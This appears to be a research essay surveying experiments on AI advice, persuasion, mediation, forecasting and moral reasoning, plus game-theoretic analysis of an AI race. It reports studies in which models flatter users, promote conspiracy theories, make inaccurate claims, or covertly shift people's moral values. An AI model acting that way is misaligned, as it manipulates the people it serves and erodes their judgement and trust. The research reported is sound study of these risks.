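Unlike a book or a radio, AI can answer questions, reason about a particular person's situation, give advice and carry out tasks. In Bangladesh, it could phone every household before a storm, explain in the local dialect how high the water would come, and find the nearest shelter with room for livestock. AI could therefore do some of the work that made earlier information useful. That work took decades, and AI might shorten it.

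An AI that warned villagers about a cyclone would still need a shelter to send them to. It would also need their trust, and a villager may be more willing to leave home for a neighbour with a megaphone than for an unfamiliar voice on the phone. The AI could earn trust by being right about several storms, but severe cyclones are rare, and each false alarm would make trust harder to earn.

AI's ability to act may matter more than its ability to explain. The famine codes depended on officials to carry them out, and these officials often had little reason to do so. A government could instead authorise an AI to release food when a harvest failed. This would solve the problem of unmotivated officials, but not of a government that didn't want to pay for relief, because the government could change the AI's instructions. People would still need some way to make the government want to provide relief,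 which in India meant elections and a local press.

Intent alignment might remove one of the problems with social media. Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to show people whatever keeps them looking. An AI operated by the reader would have no such reason, and could point out weak evidence in a story the reader was about to share. A company operating the AI could still use it to hold attention, and the AI could be perfectly intent-aligned in either case.

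AI may also make people's mistakes more alike. Early printers published both Kramer and his critics, whereas millions of people might put the same question to a few similar models. As in Condorcet's example, the majority could then be right less often even if each person was right more often. Models could reduce this danger by presenting the best opposing arguments, and people could consult models from different developers. Neither would help much if the models had all learned the same error.

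History is a better guide to AI that advises people than to AI that does most of the work itself. The printing press, for example, could not run a court or plan a shelter programme. If AI systems can do these things well, societies may need much less time to build the institutions they lack, but so far societies have only delegated such work to people.

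## Does AI advice make people judge and deliberate better?

Experiments can directly test how people respond to AI advice, which we can only infer from history. In recent years, researchers have had tens of thousands of people talk to an AI and measured what changed. The results need careful interpretation because people who change their minds may not end up with more accurate beliefs, and even more accurate beliefs may not lead to better decisions.

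### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Each person described a theory and the evidence for it, and the AI replied to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little against conspiracy theories, because people believe them for other reasons, such as loyalty to a group. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's checked claims as true and the rest as misleading.

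Newer models have a similar effect to GPT-4 Turbo. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults. In one of them, 336 believers discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and their average confidence in it fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Most of the believers who had started out thinking their theory was probably true still thought so after discussing it, but 23 percent ended up thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5 percent in the other group.

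The other experiment, which used GPT-4, changed one feature at a time to test why this works. Halving the length of the AI's answers made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the average drop shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. The experiment could only detect large differences, so the other features may still matter a little.

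These results support the hope that AI can improve public reasoning. They suggest that many believers respond to evidence that addresses their own reasons, which AI can easily find for millions of people. But the AI was instructed to argue against whatever theory the person named. Participants moved toward the view it argued for, which doesn't show that they could tell a good argument from a bad one.

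### Persuasion in the other direction

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had AI argue *for* conspiracy theories. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to misleading AI than to informative AI. But debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could reverse the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

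The instruction to be accurate helps only if the operator wants to give it. A propagandist would leave it out and choose a model that doesn't refuse.

The largest study of AI persuasion shows how much a propagandist might shift people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. On average, the models moved people's opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

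Much of the persuasion here also came from facts. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, and the most effective was to present a lot of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

However, the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.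 Accuracy may have fallen because models that had to produce many facts ran out of good ones.

If that is right, developers could make AI more truthful without making it much less persuasive. But a long list of facts, which people seem to find convincing, would be a poor sign that an AI is right.

Less powerful actors could do this too. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With this method, an open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

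Persuasion may be harder outside an experiment. The participants were paid to talk about politics. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense conversations about politics with an AI.

### Flattery

People are more likely to choose conversations with an AI that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models, when asked for personal advice, endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen because the forum had decided that they had. The models said the person was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

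In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. On seven-point scales, people in this group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other half did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

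The size of the harm is uncertain because everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, and some of the difference may have come from the other version talking people out of excuses they would normally have kept. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges users. Personal disputes are also very different from public decisions, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes similar results in other settings. In one experiment, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's views more extreme and more certain. In another, sycophantic help with a technical task made it harder for users to correct their misconceptions.

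Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build sycophantic AI. Even if an AI is intent-aligned, it might be unclear which of a user's wishes it should serve. Someone who asks about a quarrel with their sister may want to hear that they were right and also want to stay on good terms with her.

### Statements that a divided group can accept

A group may need more than accurate beliefs, since its members can agree on the facts and still want different things. The Habermas Machine, a system built by Google DeepMind, is designed to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Each member first writes an opinion on a public policy question. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the statement with the broadest predicted support, and the system revises it to take their criticisms into account.

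In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested AI mediation of group discussions in Britain and found that the discussions left groups less divided. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50 percent would mean no preference, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that the AI's statements scored higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness, and included criticisms made by people in the minority.

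These results measure whether people liked and agreed with a statement, not whether it was a good answer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't give participants any information about the subject. If everyone in a group has the same misconception about immigration, for example, the system could produce a clear and popular statement of that misconception.

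Some critics object to making consensus the goal. Volpe argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) answers in part that a statement can also set out what the group still disagrees about, and so provide an agenda for its next discussion. Such a statement seems more useful in a real conflict, where a vague one that everyone can sign may hide the dispute that matters.

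Getting people to take part could be harder than writing the statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, a statement can win broad support among participants but much less among the wider public. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI can combine the views of thousands of people, but each of them still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

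### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of judgement, because we can eventually check who was right. AI has improved at forecasting very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero would mean the teams did equally well.

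| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. The best of them may still have an edge, since four of the ten outscored every bot. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and bots, for the first time.

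The choice of AI still matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, so someone who averaged them all would have done much worse than someone who knew which ten to trust.

ForecastBench, another contest, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, arguing that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest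 in the answer. The Metaculus contest, which doesn't rely on old predictions, also points to near-parity.

Leaders often need conditional forecasts, such as an estimate of how a particular party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things that researchers still have to test. A government choosing between two policies needs a forecast for each, but nobody can check the forecast for the policy it rejects.

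*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) tested whether people forecast better with an AI's help, which these contests also don't show. It gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some had an assistant designed to give excellent forecasting advice, others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. The first two assistants each made people 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. With one unusual question excluded, the gains were 41 percent for the good assistant and 29 percent for the flawed one.

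Even flawed advice helped, which is encouraging. But the models of 2024 were much worse forecasters than professionals. Today, someone with no forecasting skill could come close to the professionals by copying a top bot's answer, so an experiment with current AI would mostly test whether people are willing to do that.

### Good advice and unchanged decisions

Medical experiments show that people can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

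In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full description, the models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. Users often left out important details, and they often failed to pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it.

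A simple model helps separate the reasons. Suppose a person would be right with probability *h* on their own and the AI is right with probability *a*, independently of the person. The person adopts the AI's answer with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, and otherwise keeps their own. Their chance of being right is then

*a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*.

If the person takes good and bad advice equally often (*r* = *w*), the calculation is the same as in the example of a society with ten decisions to make. Someone less accurate than the AI then does best by always following its advice. The doctors in Goh's study seem to have had excellent advice available and made little use of it.

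Telling good advice from bad matters more when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If both are right 70 percent of the time, always following the AI gains nothing. But someone who follows 80 percent of its good advice and only 20 percent of its bad advice would be right about 83 percent of the time.

As AI gets better, the case for simply doing what it recommends gets stronger. Always following its advice may be fine for most everyday decisions. It is more dangerous when a few errors could be catastrophic, or when someone may have tampered with the AI, because a person who always follows the advice will never catch a mistake.

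Better procedures for using AI advice can help. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with an AI that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Those who worked with the AI scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for those who used ordinary resources. This suggests that Goh's doctors could have gained more from GPT-4 with a better procedure for using it.

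### Losing the ability to check

Experiments give some support to the worry that people who rely on AI will lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam where AI wasn't allowed. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

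Using AI may also make experienced professionals worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

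Skills matter less if reliable AI is always available, just as few people now need to do long division by hand. But a country that depends on AI for intelligence analysis, for example, might need its human analysts most when an attack has cut off the AI or an enemy has corrupted it.

### Officials and rival groups

Most of the people in the persuasion, flattery and conspiracy experiments were online volunteers who spent a few minutes on a task with little at stake. The American sample in *Just the Facts* was more educated and less religious than the country as a whole, although the effect didn't reliably differ between such groups. The stakes are a bigger difference. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory in a survey loses nothing, while a minister who changes their mind may have to abandon a policy, admit a mistake and upset the people who keep them in office. The Brazilian mayors did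 act on new evidence about tax reminders, but that policy was cheap and uncontroversial.

Participants in the Habermas Machine groups didn't have to carry out what they had agreed, or trust opponents to do so. Members of rival parties or governments would have to do both, and they might also suspect that whoever ran the AI had influenced the group's statement.

In politics, people would also hear from AIs on opposing sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closest to testing this when they corrected people whom an AI had just misled. The correction worked, but the researchers delivered it themselves. Outside an experiment, a misled person would have to ask a different AI, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many would prefer to return to the one that agreed with them.

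## Can aligned AI help people work out what they should value?

People cannot check whether they value the right things the way they can check a forecast or a diagnosis, which usually proves right or wrong in the end. If they act on mistaken values, they may be unable to undo the result. During the AI transition, for example, they may have to decide whether to create billions of AIs that might be conscious, or who may settle other planets and under what rules. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before taking steps like these.

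Christiano feared that this reflection would go wrong and leave people content with the result. He told Filan that the risk resembles misalignment, because humanity doesn't get many tries at either. People could fail to reach the moral truth if there is one, and even if none exists, they could turn into people they would not now want to become. It would scare Christiano to learn that a world with AI and a world without it would settle on very different views of what is good, even though he wouldn't know which view was right.

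People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without disastrous results, as Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks such a mistake threatens humanity's future only if it puts people on the wrong path more or less permanently. So people need to avoid making irreversible choices while they are still confused, but they don't have to settle ethics before the AI transition.

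### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has described two ways that even aligned AI could damage human values. The first builds on a weakness of trained models, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. For example, an attacker can change a photo of a panda too slightly for a person to notice and still cause a model that is excellent on ordinary photos to label it a gibbon.

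Dai suspects that human values fail in a similar way. AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them pleasures far more addictive than today's video games. Even an AI that sincerely tries to help could do harm. To find what someone would like most, it has to search a huge number of possibilities, and it may pick one that appeals only because it exploits a flaw in that person's judgement. It could also come up with a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

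People often react in ways they would not endorse on reflection. For example, a gambler who can't leave the slot machine may sincerely wish that he could. This counts against the objection that a person's values can't be mistaken, because there is nothing else to measure them against.

A stronger objection is that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when their gut reactions have become unreliable. Dai accepts that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction, or that someone can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggests that Nazism and cults exploited such weaknesses without help from AI.

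Dai thinks people behave sensibly only in a small range of circumstances, but nobody has measured how far from ordinary life their moral judgement starts to fail. Life has changed enormously since 1800 without moral judgement collapsing, which suggests the range is not tiny. But people had generations to adjust to those changes and might have only a few years to adjust to AI.

### Persuasion by other people's AI

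The other problem Dai raises is that AIs serving other people could deliberately manipulate someone's values. He expects manipulating people to be easier than protecting them. A developer can measure whether people have accepted the intended view and train a model to succeed more often, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with political opinions. An AI that defends someone has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody has a good test for that. To avoid manipulation, a person could refuse all outside contact, even with friends who might be repeating what an AI told them, but they would then learn nothing from anyone else.

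Dai also thinks that people who believe their values are simple would have an advantage. Suppose one man is certain that only the spread of his religion matters. He can tell his AI to block every argument against the religion, and he can measure success by counting converts. His neighbour cares about freedom, happiness and knowledge, and isn't sure how to weigh them. She wants to hear good objections, so her AI can't simply block them, and she has no easy measure of success. The contest could therefore favour people who have reflected least on their values.

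There is some evidence that AI can shift people's moral judgements without their noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to this result. Ratings hardly changed for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

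Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but a test in which the chatbot also pushed some ratings away from the middle would have been more convincing. They infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. The conversations also had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so it is unclear how much the conversations would change anyone's behaviour.

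### Why moral advice is hard to check

An intent-aligned AI could try to give people good moral advice, but they would have trouble telling whether the advice was good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wants to rely first on experiments and proofs, but these can't settle most moral questions. Philosophy is part of what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think about an answer and argue over it, and they still disagree widely afterward.

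Predictions about the distant future have the same problem, but researchers can at least test their methods on past events. Carlsmith's later essay notes that researchers never get even this kind of feedback in ethics. Surveys can show what people have come to agree on, but not whether they are right.

This makes good moral advice hard to train for. Developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, so if they can't recognise one, they may reward answers that merely sound wise or match their own opinions. There may also be no correct answer to aim for. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, where two careful people might extend their existing moral views in different ways without either making a mistake. An AI would then have to reflect in a way that its users would endorse. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of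 this, and thinks the harder part is getting it to do so.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

During 2026 AI proved major mathematical results, and computers could check every step of some of the proofs. These results may be weak evidence of AI's ability in ethics. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) calls a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by arguing, but it has no known answer and no agreed method for reaching one. The paper gives mathematical questions as a clear example of questions that are not conceptual.

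Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind, and rated the quality of each critique. One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A proof checker would accept this argument because the conclusion follows. But the claim that all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is partly a moral claim, since it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do. One critique objected instead that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because that premise only reports what she believes. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

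Newer and larger models generally agreed more with the human ratings. GPT-5 did best, with a weighted error of 0.080 when ranking critiques, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. But reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without such reasoning, and found that it reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Their best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

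These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do much better. One person supplied about two-thirds of the ratings, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. Still, it is encouraging that models got better at judging philosophical arguments as they became more generally capable.

Training a model directly on moral arguments has given less encouraging results. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. Its preferences matched human raters' fairly well, at least when the humans clearly favoured one argument. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

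| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After the training, the model used "must" and "should" more often and stuck to its verdicts, but its judgments were no better. Someone who took consistency and confidence as signs of wisdom would have thought the training had worked. A larger model might learn more than a style, but its developers would find it just as hard to tell whether it had.

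A language model's moral verdicts can also depend on how someone asks for them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models mostly kept their verdicts when researchers made superficial changes to a story, but often changed them when researchers told the story from another point of view. Changing how they asked for a verdict had the largest effect.

### Arguments without verdicts

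People could get much of the benefit of AI by having it supply arguments, objections and thought experiments, then deciding for themselves what to value. This kind of help would be easier to check than verdicts from AI, because philosophers who disagree about a moral theory often agree about which objections to it are serious. Carlsmith suggests testing it by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people who miss them on their own can find them with AI.

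AI already seems good at finding relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list the points that a good analysis of each of a set of moral dilemmas should cover, and compared the results with lists philosophers had already written for the same dilemmas. Lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. In a comparison of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, points that appeared only in a model's list outnumbered those only in the philosophers' list by more than two to one.

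Zhu and Lazar used AI to compare the lists, and by that measure the small model Mistral 7B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model. Listing considerations therefore seems to be easy for AI, and a good list is little evidence that a model can weigh the considerations. But people who want to make up their own minds may mainly need the list.

People who get moral advice from an AI might not use its arguments, though. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) had 1,269 people read some advice, then asked them whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger and gave reasons, 70 percent said it would be right, compared with 27 percent when ChatGPT argued against it. When ChatGPT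 gave no reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Advice from an unnamed "moral advisor" had much the same effect, with or without reasons.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of an uncomfortable dilemma. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, AI persuaded people much less when it didn't use evidence and reasoning. The advice in Krügel and colleagues' study came from the ChatGPT of December 2022, and people might examine the reasons more carefully if they faced a real decision. But if a verdict can make people ignore the arguments that come with it, an AI meant to help them think should probably leave the verdict out.

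Even then, the AI has to choose which arguments to present and how. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict that people will answer a question differently depending on how it explains the question. The AI can't choose an explanation by asking people which they would prefer, because how it asks could affect that answer too. Intent alignment offers little guidance here, since what the operator wants depends on what the AI does.

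### Intent alignment as a stepping stone

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks people can't safely stay in charge of powerful AI forever because someone malevolent will eventually get control of it. He sees intent alignment as a stepping stone to value alignment, in which an AI acts on humanity's values instead of an operator's instructions. He would start with AI that follows instructions because people can correct it. If it planned to cure cancer by eliminating humans, its operator could ask about the plan and tell it to stop. People could later have a superintelligent AI of this kind work out how to achieve value alignment.

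Some critics reply that human values are too poorly defined to align an AI with. Herd thinks aligning AI with something close to common human preferences would be good enough, and would lead to a world most people would consider far better than any so far. He admits his plan is not great. For example, someone could use their own AI to seize permanent control before the work was finished, so he agrees that the plan requires limits on who can have such AI.

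Another difficulty with the plan is that people would have to judge whether the new AI's values were good enough before handing over power. They would be better able to judge this if AI had already helped them reflect, but less able if it had damaged their values in the ways Dai describes.

One way to prepare is to make AI better at philosophy first. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes an "escalating ladder" that starts with philosophers evaluating AIs and aims to create AIs that are better at philosophy than people. It also considers whether superintelligence will be good at philosophy by default. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves are judging the *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI. The results, due at the end of January, will give some idea of how much professional philosophers respect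 AI's arguments, though philosophers often respect arguments whose conclusions they reject.

Carlsmith proposes an order of work similar to Herd's. People would first build AIs that don't go rogue, use them for tasks that don't need subtle moral judgement, and later get their help with questions that do. Decisions about settling space could perhaps wait until then, but people would need protection against manipulation before then, because the AIs they worked with would already be capable of it.

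## Could AI help rivals stop racing and keep agreements?

People can put off an irreversible choice, such as how to settle space, only if no rival makes it for them. The same is true of building superintelligence. Two governments might each prefer to take another ten years to build it, but hurry because each expects the other to hurry. AI could explain the danger to both, find terms they would accept, check that they comply and perhaps punish whoever doesn't.

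### Advisers that both sides trust

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that good advice could do much of this. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever more capable AI faster than anyone can control. His argument depends on people having AI advisers they trust, on the advisers deserving this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and on the advisers sharing enough standards of evidence to trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, he argues, such advisers would warn everyone against it, and humanity could coordinate around the warning.

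Goldhaber imagines this happening in two ways. Members of the public might learn from their advisers what they stand to lose, and realise that everyone else is getting similar advice. People who had kept quiet because they thought few others agreed would then speak up. Governments might also use advisers to work out how rivals would respond to each move, so that nobody started a conflict by mistake. He opposes building advisers to argue for a halt, because people would have no reason to trust an adviser whose conclusion had been chosen in advance.

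He lists six doubts himself. Advisers may flatter users and entrench what they already believe. It may be too hard to check whether policy advice is wise. Developers have an incentive to make their models play down the dangers of AI. Many groups will advertise their AI as truthful, and users may be unable to tell which AI actually is. People may gradually go from taking AI's advice to letting it decide for them. And trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than AI that is merely more capable.

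His follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that some people may listen to cautious models while others race ahead. A commenter asked whether developers could improve AI's judgement in subjects with little data, such as strategy, without making it more capable in general. If they can't, work on better AI advisers meant to warn about the intelligence explosion would speed it up.

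Even if someone overcame all these difficulties, an honest adviser that served one government might tell it to race.

### When good advice is enough

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in made-up units.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

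If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an AI that explained it perfectly to both governments would only confirm that each should race.

Inspection can change this. Suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability *p*, and getting caught costs it *s*. A lone racer then expects 4 − *ps*, so a country whose rival is slowing does better by slowing too if

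*p* × *s* > 1.

A penalty of 2 deters cheating if inspectors catch more than half of it, and a penalty of 5 does if they catch more than 20 percent. If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *f*, then (*p* − *f*) × *s* has to exceed 1, where *p* is the probability of catching a cheater and *s* is the penalty. With a penalty of 5, a 10 percent chance of false accusation raises the share of cheating they must catch from 20 to 30 percent.

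Now suppose there are no inspections, but a lone racer gets only 2.5 because winning is dangerous. Each country then prefers to slow if the other slows, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Mutual trust is enough to get both countries to slow, but each has to think the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

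Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than people assume. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the country places no value on extinction, it should prefer slowing together to racing alone as long as it values a shared world at least 56 percent as much as a world it leads. A leader who wrongly believed that racing added no risk would race anyway. Goldhaber's advisers could correct that mistake, or show two frightened governments that they share the same fear. But they would have to convince both sides, because a leader who still thinks racing is safe will race whatever the other does, and the other will probably race too.

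Much of the danger in Carlsmith's example comes from AI that its builders can't control. Intent alignment would remove that danger and give the winner of the race an obedient AI. Solving alignment could therefore turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma and make rivals depend more on inspections and penalties.

### AI as a go-between

Negotiators often miss terms that would suit both sides, because revealing what they want gives the other side leverage. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested whether AI could find such terms. In the study, 344 Americans negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After pairs in a randomly chosen group reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a better deal, which took effect only if both accepted. A buyer who urgently needed the domain could admit it, because the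 price was already settled.

Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. On a seven-point scale, people in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64, compared with 4.90 for those who had no AI. The AI almost never changed the price, but it added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from being interviewed, which the other group wasn't, and nobody checked whether the added terms were worth anything in practice. The method is also less suited to governments than to people selling web domains. A buyer's deadline is no longer useful to the seller once they agree on a price, but a rival who learns about a gap in a country's missile defences can exploit it long after signing a treaty.

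AI may also help calm people down. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play a seller in an angry dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. A mediator based on GPT-5 reduced negative emotion more than human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it led to better deals was weak. The human mediators were paid online workers with a short list of instructions, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with professional diplomats. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested models on cross-cultural disputes and found that less than a third of their judgments about when to intervene were correct, though training on examples improved their timing.

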